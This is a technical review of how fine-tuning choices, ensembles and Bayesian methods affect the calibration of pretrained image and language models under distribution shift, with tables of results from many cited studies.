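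Disagreement can still rank models correctly by accuracy when their calibration is poor. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports a rank correlation between agreement and accuracy of 0.93 on ImageNet-R and 0.98 on RxRx1, a set of microscope images, although calibration was much worse on RxRx1. However, a correct ranking doesn't show how accurate each model is, which is needed to calculate the signed gap between confidence and accuracy.

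A more elaborate method uses many models to estimate accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, models' accuracies on familiar and shifted data lie close to a straight line after a standard rescaling. The rates at which pairs of models agree on the two kinds of data often follow the same line. Developers can therefore fit the line to agreement rates, which can be measured without labels, and use it to estimate each model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data.

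*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) shows where this fails. Models with 92% to 95% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images had between 10% and 50% accuracy on images with added noise, and estimates of their accuracy on the noisy images were off by 12.0 points on average. Adapting the models to the unlabelled noisy images restored the linear relationship between clean and noisy accuracy and reduced the average error to 2.3 points.

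An error in estimated accuracy produces an equal error in the estimated gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Developers could still detect serious overconfidence if the error were 2 points, but they might miss it if the error were 12. Adaptation may also change the gap itself. The method behind the 2.3-point figure works by making the model's predictions less uncertain, so developers would need to measure mean confidence again afterwards.

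Estimating calibration error also doesn't require new labels if only the frequency of each class changes, for example because a disease becomes more common. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) reweights the old labelled examples to match the new frequencies, then computes calibration error from them. The method requires cases of each class to look the same as before, so it wouldn't work for a new scanner that changes the images.

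### What one in-distribution test supports

A single test on familiar data indicates how well calibrated a model will be on more data from the same source. It can also reveal a general bias in confidence that is worth correcting. But it does not put an upper limit on calibration error for data from other sources, as Dan and Roth's MNLI results for temperature-scaled models show.

If the models differ clearly in accuracy on the test, the more accurate one is a reasonable choice for use under shift, though Lehmann and colleagues' results with sensor noise show that this choice can fail. A difference of a point or so in ECE is not a good reason to prefer one model. A small labelled sample from the new source is far more informative. With 400 examples and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the signed gap is about 2.5 points, small enough to detect overconfidence of 10 points.

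## How the fine-tuning method affects calibration under shift

The choice of fine-tuning method can greatly affect how well a pretrained model is calibrated on new data. Fine-tuning adapts the network to a fairly small and narrow set of examples, which can undo part of the benefit of pretraining. Methods that change the network less usually give a lower expected calibration error (ECE) under shift. Low-rank adapters are the most popular of these methods, and much of their benefit seems to come from fitting the training data less closely.

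### Feature distortion

In a classifier built on a pretrained network, the pretrained layers turn each input into a list of numbers, called its features, and a new output layer turns the features into a score for each answer. The output layer usually starts with random weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues argue in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) that this random start can damage the pretrained layers.

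Full fine-tuning updates the pretrained layers and the output layer together. The output layer's first scores are nearly meaningless, so the errors are large, and training reduces them partly by changing the pretrained layers. This alters the features of inputs that resemble the training examples more than those of other inputs. The output layer adjusts to the altered features, so it no longer fits unfamiliar inputs, whose features remain close to the original ones. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

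They prove it for a simplified network that predicts $v^\top Bx$, where $B$ stands for the pretrained layers and $v$ for the output layer. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds the right answers, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

Every update to $B$ is therefore a combination of training inputs. If $u$ is orthogonal to all of them ($Xu = 0$), training never changes $Bu$.

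Suppose each input has two numbers and the right answer is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. The pretrained layers compute the feature $x_1 + x_2$, so an output weight of 2 would be correct everywhere. But in the training data, $x_2$ is always zero. If the output weight starts at zero and full fine-tuning takes very small steps, the weight ends at about 1.25 and the feature becomes about $1.6x_1 + x_2$. The network then predicts $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$, which fits the training data but is wrong whenever $x_2$ isn't zero.

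Linear probing avoids this by freezing the pretrained layers and training only the output layer. In the example, it finds the weight of 2. But it can't improve features that suit the task poorly, so Kumar and colleagues recommend linear probing first, then full fine-tuning that starts from the resulting output layer. The errors are already small when full fine-tuning begins, so the features change less.

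These are their average accuracies for image classifiers over ten distribution shifts:

| Method | In-distribution | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators closely copied the original datasets' procedures. Even when Kumar and colleagues used accuracy on the shifted test data to choose the learning rate and when to stop training early, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. The advantage depends on good pretrained features, and full fine-tuning could do better than linear probing when it started from a weaker pretrained network.

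Direct measurements of the features support the theory only in part. On Living17, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of new subtypes by 0.0167, only 11% less. The two-step method moved both by about 0.001, so it clearly preserves features. The evidence is weaker that full fine-tuning moves the features of familiar and unfamiliar images by very different amounts.

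### From accuracy to calibration

Kumar and colleagues' results concern accuracy, and higher accuracy under shift doesn't guarantee better calibration. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, measured calibration for the same three methods on three of the same datasets. These are the root-mean-square calibration errors on shifted images, in percentage points:

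| Training data and shift | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, to similar collections | 13.0 | 7.7 | 11.4 |
| DomainNet sketches, to other styles | 7.4 | 36.2 | 11.0 |
| Living17, to new subtypes | 8.8 | 7.1 | 12.6 |

The two-step method was never the best calibrated under shift. Full fine-tuning had the best average rank because it came first on two datasets, but ranks don't reflect the size of its very large error on DomainNet. Its average error was the highest, at 17.0 points, compared with 11.7 for the two-step method and 9.7 for linear probing.

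On Living17, the two-step method was 11 points more accurate than full fine-tuning on the new subtypes but had a larger calibration error. Full fine-tuning was probably underconfident on familiar images, where its calibration error was 11.3 points at an accuracy of 95.2%. Mean confidence can't exceed that accuracy by more than 4.8 points, so overconfidence is unlikely to explain the error. If the model was underconfident, the shift would have improved its calibration by lowering its accuracy toward its confidence.

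Linear probing can also raise confidence. Only the output layer can change, so its weights often grow much larger than in full fine-tuning, which makes the scores more extreme. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) measured this in RoBERTa on RTE, a small inference dataset. The overall size of the output weights grew from 0.78 to 31 with linear probing and stayed at 0.78 with full fine-tuning. Multiplying all the output weights and offsets by a constant has the same effect as changing the temperature, so temperature scaling can correct this kind of growth.

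However, the size of the output weights alone doesn't determine overconfidence. On held-out RTE examples, the two-step method had an ECE of 21.7 points and full fine-tuning had 21.2, although their output weights differed in size by a factor of about 40. Temperature scaling brought both ECEs below 6 points.

### Fine-tuning methods for text

He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, compared more methods on the text datasets that Desai and Durrett had used. They first tested pretrained RoBERTa on its original task of filling in hidden words. With 15% of the words hidden, its ECE was between 2.7 and 7.5 points on seven collections of text. They then fine-tuned it to detect paraphrases in Quora question pairs. Within three epochs, its mean confidence on Wikipedia text approached 100%, higher than on real question pairs, even though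 the question of paraphrase makes no sense for that text.

The methods limit changes to the pretrained model in different ways. Bottleneck adapters are small trainable modules that developers insert between the frozen pretrained layers. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + PQ$$

$P$ is tall and narrow, and $Q$ is short and wide. If $W_0$ is 768 × 768 and the rank is 8, $P$ and $Q$ contain 12,288 numbers in total, compared with 589,824 in $W_0$. Prefix tuning also freezes the pretrained weights, but it trains extra vectors that act like a prompt inside the attention layers.

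The remaining methods train all the weights but keep them, or the model's predictions, close to the pretrained state. One adds the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2$, which grows with the distance between the current weights $w$ and the pretrained weights $w_0$. Mixout resets randomly chosen weights to their pretrained values at each training step. Joint training continues the pretraining task alongside the new one. In the version below, the model also learns to match the original RoBERTa's predictions for hidden words in Wikipedia text.

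He and colleagues averaged these results over five runs, without temperature scaling:

| Method | ECE, MNLI | ECE, TwitterPPDB | ECE, HellaSWAG | Accuracy, SNLI | Accuracy, QQP | Accuracy, SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4.06 | 10.09 | 8.80 | 91.89 | 91.26 | 83.98 |
| Bottleneck adapters | 1.98 | 9.84 | 11.13 | 91.30 | 90.18 | 82.37 |
| LoRA | 1.70 | 8.55 | 4.38 | 89.86 | 88.54 | 80.01 |
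| Prefix tuning | 1.53 | 8.02 | 5.76 | 89.08 | 87.67 | 80.66 |
| Distance penalty | 0.87 | 8.01 | 8.21 | 91.09 | 89.95 | 84.15 |
| Mixout | 1.14 | 5.75 | 7.52 | 90.70 | 89.77 | 83.17 |
| Joint training | 1.20 | 1.27 | 5.23 | 91.74 | 90.50 | 83.51 |

The ECE columns are for shifted data and the accuracy columns are for in-distribution data. Under shift, every alternative had a lower ECE than full fine-tuning, except bottleneck adapters on HellaSWAG. The absolute improvement on MNLI was small because full fine-tuning had an ECE of only 4 points there. On TwitterPPDB, where ECE was highest, the three methods with frozen weights lowered it by about 2 points or less.

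### Why adapters are often better calibrated

LoRA and similar methods could improve calibration because they leave the pretrained weights intact or because they fit the training data less closely. The second explanation has more support.

The three methods that freeze all the pretrained weights still differed in calibration. On each of the three tasks, the method with the lowest accuracy on familiar data had the lowest ECE on shifted data, and the method with the highest accuracy had the highest ECE. A difference in fit would produce this pattern, but the methods also differ in where and how they modify the network, so the pattern doesn't prove that fit is the cause.

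LoRA's low ECE on HellaSWAG may also come from underconfidence on SWAG, the familiar dataset, where its ECE was 5.12 points, compared with 1.38 for full fine-tuning. If LoRA was underconfident on SWAG and overconfident on HellaSWAG, its signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) rose by 9.5 points. The rise for full fine-tuning would be between 7.4 and 10.2 points, so LoRA's confidence may not have followed the drop in accuracy any better than full fine-tuning's did. He and colleagues don't report the signed gaps that would settle this.

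Temperature scaling removed LoRA's calibration advantage on RTE. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* reports an ECE of 11.9 points for LoRA and 21.2 for full fine-tuning before scaling, and 6.2 and 5.1 after it. This test used in-distribution data, but it suggests that LoRA was better calibrated before scaling mostly because it was less confident overall.

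The same work gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In a simplified linear network, LoRA approximates full fine-tuning except that it scales down the part of training that changes the features. The amount of scaling depends on settings such as the rank, so LoRA with other settings could behave much like full fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found a related effect when they gave T5 bottleneck adapters 1 to 1,024 units wide. Confidence tended to rise with width, which they attribute to a closer fit to the training data.

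None of these comparisons is a direct test, which would train models with LoRA and with full fine-tuning to the same training loss, apply temperature scaling to both, and then compare their calibration on shifted data.

### Keeping the model's predictions close to the original

Joint training gives the best evidence that preserving pretrained abilities can make confidence respond better to a shift. On TwitterPPDB, its ECE was 8.8 points lower than that of full fine-tuning. Both models had a low ECE on QQP, so a difference in confidence before the shift can account for at most 3.4 of those points. The jointly trained model also lost less accuracy, which accounts for another 1.1. If the fully fine-tuned model was overconfident throughout on the tweets, at least 4 points must have come from the jointly trained model's confidence falling further, or rising less, when the data changed.

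The choice of text for the continued pretraining task affected calibration. When He and colleagues used the fine-tuning data instead of Wikipedia, ECE on TwitterPPDB was 6.49 points. Varied text may keep the model from treating every input as a question pair. Joint training took about twice as long as full fine-tuning on two of the three tasks, and the Wikipedia version requires text like that used in pretraining.

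A different approach lowers confidence on artificial examples without trying to preserve the pretrained model. In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) added two penalties to BERT's training. One uses slightly altered training examples with blended labels, so that confidence changes smoothly between classes. The other penalises confident answers to examples that are altered more strongly, in the direction that most increases the model's error.

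On familiar data from a set of newsgroup posts in 20 categories, the two penalties lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 11.6 points to 4.4, while temperature scaling lowered it to 8.2. Kong and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar data used texts that belonged to none of the training categories, so they measured how well low confidence identified such texts, not calibration. The penalties greatly improved this detection.

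### Recent results with Llama 3

LoRA can leave a much larger model badly overconfident. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B with LoRA on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The trainable matrices had less than 0.1% as many parameters as the model. The paper then tested the fine-tuned model on harder questions of the same kind (ARC-Challenge), another science dataset (SciQ) and questions about everyday situations (CommonsenseQA).

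Their new method, EUA-Cal, keeps a copy of the model from very early in fine-tuning, or from before it. During training, it penalises the model for moving away from that copy's predictions. A second penalty uses the copy's features, giving more cautious targets to questions that lie between the typical examples of different answers. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE:

| Test data | Plain LoRA | EUA-Cal |
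|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (in-distribution) | 92.81 / 6.54 | 92.72 / 1.67 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.81 / 18.25 | 77.59 / 9.25 |
| SciQ | 92.43 / 6.72 | 92.17 / 2.50 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.07 / 25.42 | 73.11 / 12.48 |

EUA-Cal cut ECE by about half or more on every shifted dataset. Part of this improvement already appeared on ARC-Easy. If plain LoRA was overconfident throughout, the rest means that EUA-Cal's confidence fell at least 3 points more than plain LoRA's from ARC-Easy to both ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Lowering a model's general confidence with temperature scaling can also make its confidence fall more under shift, so the larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that EUA-Cal detects the shift better. Xie and colleagues compared EUA-Cal with ten other calibration methods on these datasets, but not with temperature scaling.

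Much of plain LoRA's calibration error on the new data came from the difficulty of the questions. Fine-tuning Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge itself gave an ECE of 17.24 points on that dataset, only one point lower than fine-tuning on ARC-Easy. On SciQ, the ECE was 6.42 after fine-tuning on SciQ and 6.72 after fine-tuning on ARC-Easy. Unfamiliarity can't have been the main cause of the error on these two datasets, because training on them hardly reduced it.

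EUA-Cal lost some of its benefit under shift. Its ECE on ARC-Challenge was 3.60 points after training on that dataset and 9.25 after training on ARC-Easy.

### Prompts and small training sets

In-context learning puts labelled examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't distort the pretrained features. But when labelled data are scarce, instruction-tuned models can still be miscalibrated, whether developers put the examples in the prompt or fine-tune on them. Combining predictions from several prompts that differ in wording or examples can make the confidence more reliable.

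Avoiding fine-tuning doesn't always help under shift either. In Saeed and colleagues' test, fine-tuning improved the calibration of both Qwen3 models on shifted data. The comparison by He and colleagues includes prefix tuning but no prompts with examples, so it doesn't show where in-context learning would have ranked.

LoRA can overfit small training sets, which makes a model's probabilities worse. *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks* (Estienne, Vera and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to adapt language models to tasks such as classifying sentiment, news topics and customers' intents. LoRA greatly improved the answers, but because the models overfitted, the probabilities were worse than they could have been. The main measure of the probabilities was cross-entropy, another name for the negative log-likelihood, which rewards accuracy as well as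 calibration. The paper studied adaptation to a task, so its results don't show how calibration changes under shift.

Recalibrating on the examples used for fine-tuning did not help. An overfitted model is both confident and correct on those examples, so they don't show that it is overconfident elsewhere. Setting some examples aside for recalibration avoids this problem but leaves fewer for fine-tuning, and it gave poorer results than Estienne and colleagues' three-stage training procedure. Their procedure combines fine-tuning with recalibration and gave better probabilities and fewer errors than either alone.

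They also found that temperature scaling often worked poorly on the language models' scores. A more flexible correction, which also shifts the score of each class, did significantly better. One reason may be that a single temperature can't correct a model that favours some label words over others.

### Training length, learning rate and uneven tuning

Longer fine-tuning can make a model much more confident while barely improving its accuracy, consistent with the rise in confidence that Chen and colleagues observed. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4% between an early and a late stage of fine-tuning on SciQ, while its ECE on familiar data rose from 2.8 points to 6.3. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 95.3% to 96.7% and ECE from 2.4 to 3.1. The increase in calibration error therefore varies between models, and a developer who chooses the stopping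 point by accuracy alone may not notice it.

The learning rate matters as well as the number of steps. The two-step method gave acceptable results on DomainNet and Living17 only when Trivedi and colleagues used very small learning rates in the second step and froze the network's normalisation statistics. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, and experiments by He and colleagues used one 10 to 20 times as high. Training with both methods for the same number of epochs therefore doesn't mean that they fit the data equally closely.

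Their comparison also tuned some methods more carefully than others. Full fine-tuning used one fixed learning rate, whereas LoRA, bottleneck adapters and prefix tuning used the best of six, judged by accuracy on familiar data. For joint training, the team searched over several settings using validation data from both the familiar and the shifted datasets, which gave it information that developers normally lack. Joint training on QQP also kept its learning rate constant during training, while full fine-tuning lowered its rate. The jointly trained QQP model produced the TwitterPPDB result, so some of its 8.8-point advantage may come from tuning.

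Xie and colleagues adjusted EUA-Cal's early copy to each model and dataset but kept label smoothing fixed at 0.05. Kong and colleagues instead searched for the best settings for most of the competing methods and used one set of values for their own method on all six datasets.

Even full fine-tuning, the usual baseline, can give conflicting results. Kumar and colleagues found it less accurate than linear probing on STL, a shifted test set for CIFAR-10 (82.4% against 85.1%), while Trivedi and colleagues found it more accurate by at least 3 points. Differences this large in the baseline's accuracy can affect its calibration more than the choice between two similar fine-tuning methods does.

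## Whether pretrained models still need ensembles and Bayesian methods

Developers can also improve calibration by averaging the predictions of several models, which lowers confidence on inputs where the predictions differ. This works well for networks trained from scratch. Pretrained models can benefit too, but fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network often make such similar predictions that averaging them changes little.

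### Why averaging lowers confidence

A deep ensemble consists of several networks that developers train separately, usually from different random starting weights. Its prediction is the average of the members' probabilities. In this invented example, three models classify a familiar photograph and a shifted image, such as a sketch. The figures are the probabilities of cat, dog and fox, in percent:

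| | Familiar photograph | Shifted image |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 / 6 / 4 | 85 / 10 / 5 |
| Model B | 92 / 5 / 3 | 14 / 80 / 6 |
| Model C | 88 / 7 / 5 | 72 / 21 / 7 |
| Average | 90 / 6 / 4 | 57 / 37 / 6 |

On the familiar photograph, the ensemble is as confident as its members. On the shifted image, the members' average confidence is 79%, but one of them predicts a different answer, so the ensemble's confidence is 57%.

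An ensemble can never be more confident than its members are on average. If $p_{m,k}$ is the probability that member $m$ of $M$ gives to answer $k$, then

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_{m,k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \max_k\, p_{m,k}$$

When all the members of an ensemble choose the same answer, the ensemble's confidence equals their average confidence. Averaging their predictions therefore lowers confidence only on inputs where members choose different answers.

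The effect on the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) follows directly. Let $\bar g$ be the members' average gap, $d$ the confidence lost through disagreement and $h$ the accuracy that the ensemble gains over its average member. The ensemble's gap is

$$g_{\text{ens}} = \bar g - d - h$$

Averaging improves calibration when the members are overconfident, but it makes the ensemble underconfident when they are already well calibrated. It helps most under shift if the members disagree more on unfamiliar data, because $d$ then grows as accuracy falls. If all the members make the same confident mistake, averaging doesn't correct it.

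### Bayesian methods

Bayesian methods reach a similar average by a different route. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well, and ordinary training picks one of them. A Bayesian treatment keeps a probability distribution over the weights, called the posterior, and averages the predictions of all the settings in proportion to their probability:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta$$

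Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. Weights that fit the training data equally well may give different answers on unfamiliar inputs, which makes the averaged prediction less confident there. The average can't be computed exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it.

The simplest method is Monte Carlo dropout. Many networks use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at prediction time, runs the network several times on the same input and averages the results. It needs only one trained network, but several runs per prediction.

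The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network and places a bell curve around its weights. The width depends on how sharply the training loss rises as a weight moves away from its fitted value $\hat w$. If the total loss near that value is $L_0 + \frac{c}{2}(w - \hat w)^2$, the bell curve has variance $1/c$. A weight with $c = 100$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. The data constrain a weight with $c = 4$ less, so its standard deviation is 0.5. Developers often apply the method only to the last layer to save computation.

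Variational inference learns an average and a spread for each weight during training, and this is harder to do well in a large network. SWAG records the weights at intervals during training and fits a bell curve to them. For large language models, developers can treat only the small adapter matrices of LoRA as uncertain and keep the pretrained weights fixed.

### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia and colleagues compared most of these approaches on handwritten digits, photographs, newsgroup posts, online advertisements and genetic sequences. For photographs, they trained ResNets from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then applied 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE over the corrupted datasets, in percentage points:

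| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Variational inference | 6.4 | 18.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 13.5 | 27.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 |
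| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Under mild corruption, several methods had similarly low ECE. As the corruption became more severe, the ensemble's ECE became the lowest. On ImageNet, the upper quartile of its ECE was about half that of dropout, the next best method. The ensemble was also the most accurate under shift, and higher accuracy alone narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy.

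The last-layer methods helped little on CIFAR-10. They average over different output layers but use the same features, so they can't represent uncertainty about the features.

Ensembles were not the best method on every dataset. On the advertising data, where the shift replaced categories with random ones, the ensemble's median ECE was 10.0 points, compared with 9.7 for the ordinary network and 8.5 for dropout. Variational inference was the best method on the digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get working on ImageNet.

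An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times the training, storage and computation of one. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Dropout stores only one network, but each prediction in the photograph experiments required running it 128 times, which took more computation than the ensemble.

### One pretrained model against an ensemble trained from scratch

That comparison included no pretrained photograph models, so it can't show whether pretraining makes ensembles unnecessary. *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) provides one of the few direct tests. It compares fine-tuned ViTs with the best published results for ResNet-50s trained from scratch, which already used a range of uncertainty methods. The task was to diagnose diabetic retinopathy from retinal scans, with a shift to different equipment and a different patient population.

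The comparison uses the negative log-likelihood, which also rewards accuracy. Lower is better:

| Model | Accuracy, in-distribution | Log-likelihood loss, in-distribution | Accuracy, shifted | Log-likelihood loss, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, from scratch | 90.9 | 0.29 | 86.8 | 1.07 |
| Best ensemble, from scratch | 91.6 | 0.25 | 87.6 | 0.92 |
| One ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 89.8 | 0.32 | 87.2 | 0.59 |
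| One ViT, pretrained on Google's JFT web images | 88.7 | 0.30 | 85.5 | 0.49 |

On the shifted scans, the best from-scratch ensemble had a loss 0.15 lower than the best single from-scratch model. The ViT pretrained on JFT had a loss 0.43 lower than the ensemble's, although it was about 2 points less accurate, so its advantage must have come from better probabilities. On familiar scans, the ensemble had a lower loss and higher accuracy than the ViT.

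Under shift, the ensemble had a loss of 0.92 even though it was right 87.6% of the time. Always giving 50% to each of the two diagnoses would produce a lower loss, 0.69. A wrong answer with 99.9% confidence adds a loss of 6.9, so even a modest share of such mistakes can outweigh many good predictions. Averaging evidently left many very confident mistakes in place.

These results suggest that one large pretrained model can perform better under shift than an ensemble of smaller networks trained from scratch. They don't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the ViTs were also much larger, with about 325 million parameters compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50. Temperature scaling might also have removed much of the ensemble's loss.

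### Fine-tuned copies of the same model

A pretrained model could still benefit from ensembling. The way to build an ensemble with the least compute is to fine-tune the same pretrained network several times, each time with a different randomly initialized output layer or a different order of training examples. Xiao and colleagues averaged the predictions of five such copies for each of their text models. Of the methods they compared, temperature scaling reduced ECE most, followed by dropout and then the ensemble. Variational inference on the last layer raised ECE.

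This nearly reverses the ranking that Ovadia and colleagues found under severe corruption. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the ensemble was weak because all its members started from the same pretrained weights, so their errors were strongly correlated. The members therefore disagreed too little for $d$ in the formula to be large. Developers can also combine temperature scaling with ensembling, although the ranking presents them as alternatives.

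Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, found the same weakness on two text datasets from WILDS. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, to detect toxic comments and to predict the star ratings of product reviews. Ensembles were no more accurate than single models and almost never better calibrated. Last-layer variational inference gave the highest accuracy but did not improve calibration, and on the reviews it was much more overconfident than ordinary fine-tuning. SWAG was the least confident method on both tasks, which made it underconfident on the reviews.

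Their image results were very different. They fine-tuned convolutional networks on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, satellite images from new years and microscope images from new laboratory batches. Ensembles were clearly more accurate and better calibrated than any single model, Bayesian or not, even though their members also started from the same pretrained weights. Adding a Bayesian method to each member improved the results only slightly further. When single models were already fairly well calibrated, ensembles tended to become underconfident, as the formula predicts.

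A shared starting point therefore can't be the whole reason the text ensembles failed. Seligmann and colleagues ruled out shorter training as a likely cause, since the toxic-comment models received 84,000 updates and the wildlife models 97,000. The number of possible answers may matter, because ensemble members have fewer ways to disagree when there are fewer classes. The image tasks had between 62 and 1,139 classes, while the text tasks had two and five. Both text tasks also used DistilBERT, so the failure could be specific to that network.

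### Separately pretrained members

Tran and colleagues measured the cost of sharing pretrained weights more directly. They compared one image model with four fine-tuned copies of it and with four models that they had pretrained separately. They did this for standard ViTs and for mixture-of-experts ViTs, which send each image patch through only a few of many subnetworks. The figures are combined scores for uncertainty, which include calibration and the detection of unfamiliar classes, and higher is better:

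| Type of model | One model | Four fine-tuned copies | Four separately pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ViT | 92.71 | 92.83 | 93.44 |
| Mixture of experts | 91.97 | 92.82 | 93.51 |

The fine-tuned copies improved the standard ViT's scores by only about a sixth as much as separate pretraining did, but improved the mixture of experts' scores by more than half as much. All the differences are small, and because the scores combine many tests, they don't show how much ECE changed. The results still support the idea that an ensemble loses much of its value when its members share pretraining.

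Separate pretraining is very expensive, so Tran and colleagues also used a cheaper method called BatchEnsemble. The members share one large weight matrix $W_0$, and each member $i$ multiplies its entries by a simple pattern of its own:

$$W_i = W_0 \circ r_i s_i^\top$$

The symbol $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $r_i$ and $s_i$ are vectors. For a 768 × 768 matrix, each ensemble member adds 1,536 numbers to the 589,824 that all members share. On ImageNet, using the method during both pretraining and fine-tuning worked better than using it during fine-tuning alone.

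Plex models combine BatchEnsemble with a last layer designed to represent uncertainty. Compared with ordinary pretrained models, they lowered average ECE on shifted data by roughly 3 points for both images and text. Pretrained models can still gain from uncertainty methods, although this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from averaging the ensemble members' predictions.

In the extreme case, ensemble members share all their features. Lehmann and colleagues found that deep ensembles of this kind, built on frozen satellite-image encoders, could not counteract the loss of calibration under shift.

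### Combining different foundation models

The strongest evidence for ensembles of pretrained models comes from Roschewitz and colleagues, who averaged random sets of three classifiers from their eight image tasks. Ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members, whether the members started from random weights or from foundation models. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models were the best calibrated overall, with far lower errors than ensembles trained from scratch.

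These results don't contradict the weak results for copies of one model. The study's 180 fine-tuned classifiers amount to one for each combination of foundation model, task and training loss. An ensemble whose members shared a task and a loss therefore had to combine three different foundation models, such as DINOv2, CLIP and MAE. These models differed in pretraining data and objectives, so they were more likely to make different mistakes. Developers can build such an ensemble from published models without paying for any pretraining.

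The study also compared temperature scaling before and after averaging. Scaling each member first gave lower ECE on shifted data, while scaling the finished ensemble often gave lower ECE on familiar data. The formula for the gap may explain this. Suppose three members are calibrated on familiar data, each with 85% accuracy and 85% mean confidence. Averaging might raise accuracy to 87% and lower confidence to 82%, leaving the ensemble 5 points underconfident. If a shift then raises the gap by 12 points, the ensemble is 7 points overconfident. Scaling after averaging would remove the initial underconfidence, so the same shift would leave the ensemble about 12 points overconfident.

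On this account, scaling before averaging works better under shift partly because it leaves the ensemble underconfident on familiar data, much as label smoothing does. That underconfidence may also explain why adding unrelated texture images to the held-out data helped single models but often harmed ensembles. Signed gaps between confidence and accuracy would test both explanations, but Roschewitz and colleagues don't report them.

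Some earlier studies found that ensembles improve calibration, while Rahaman and Thiery reported in 2021 that an ensemble is not necessarily better calibrated than its members. Both can be true, because averaging improves calibration when the members are overconfident and can worsen it when they are not.

### Ensembles and Bayesian methods for LoRA

Storing several complete copies of a large language model is often impractical. LoRA ensembles need much less storage because their members can share the frozen pretrained weights. For a 768 × 768 matrix, five adapters of rank 8 together add about a tenth of the matrix's size. Each member still needs its own run through the network, so LoRA doesn't reduce computation in the same way.

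Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, found that LoRA ensembles improved both accuracy and uncertainty estimates, with or without additional regularisation. But the members of such an ensemble share all their pretrained weights and differ only in their small adapters. The results for fine-tuned copies of BERT-style models suggest that these members will disagree less than separately pretrained models would.

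Laplace-LoRA, introduced in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023), needs only one model, fine-tuned once. After ordinary fine-tuning, it measures how sharply the loss rises around the adapter weights and uses the resulting bell curve over those weights to adjust the predictions. Restricting the calculation to the adapters keeps the extra memory small. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested it on other science questions and on MMLU subjects. Laplace-LoRA was considerably better calibrated than ordinary LoRA.

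A successor, *BLoB* (2024), learns the width of the distribution over adapter weights during fine-tuning instead of estimating it afterwards. It can average predictions from several random draws of those weights, which takes more computation for each answer. Both methods spread probability around one fine-tuned solution, so neither provides the variety of separately pretrained models. Part of their benefit may be a general reduction in confidence, which temperature scaling could provide with less computation.

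### Whether one larger model would do as well

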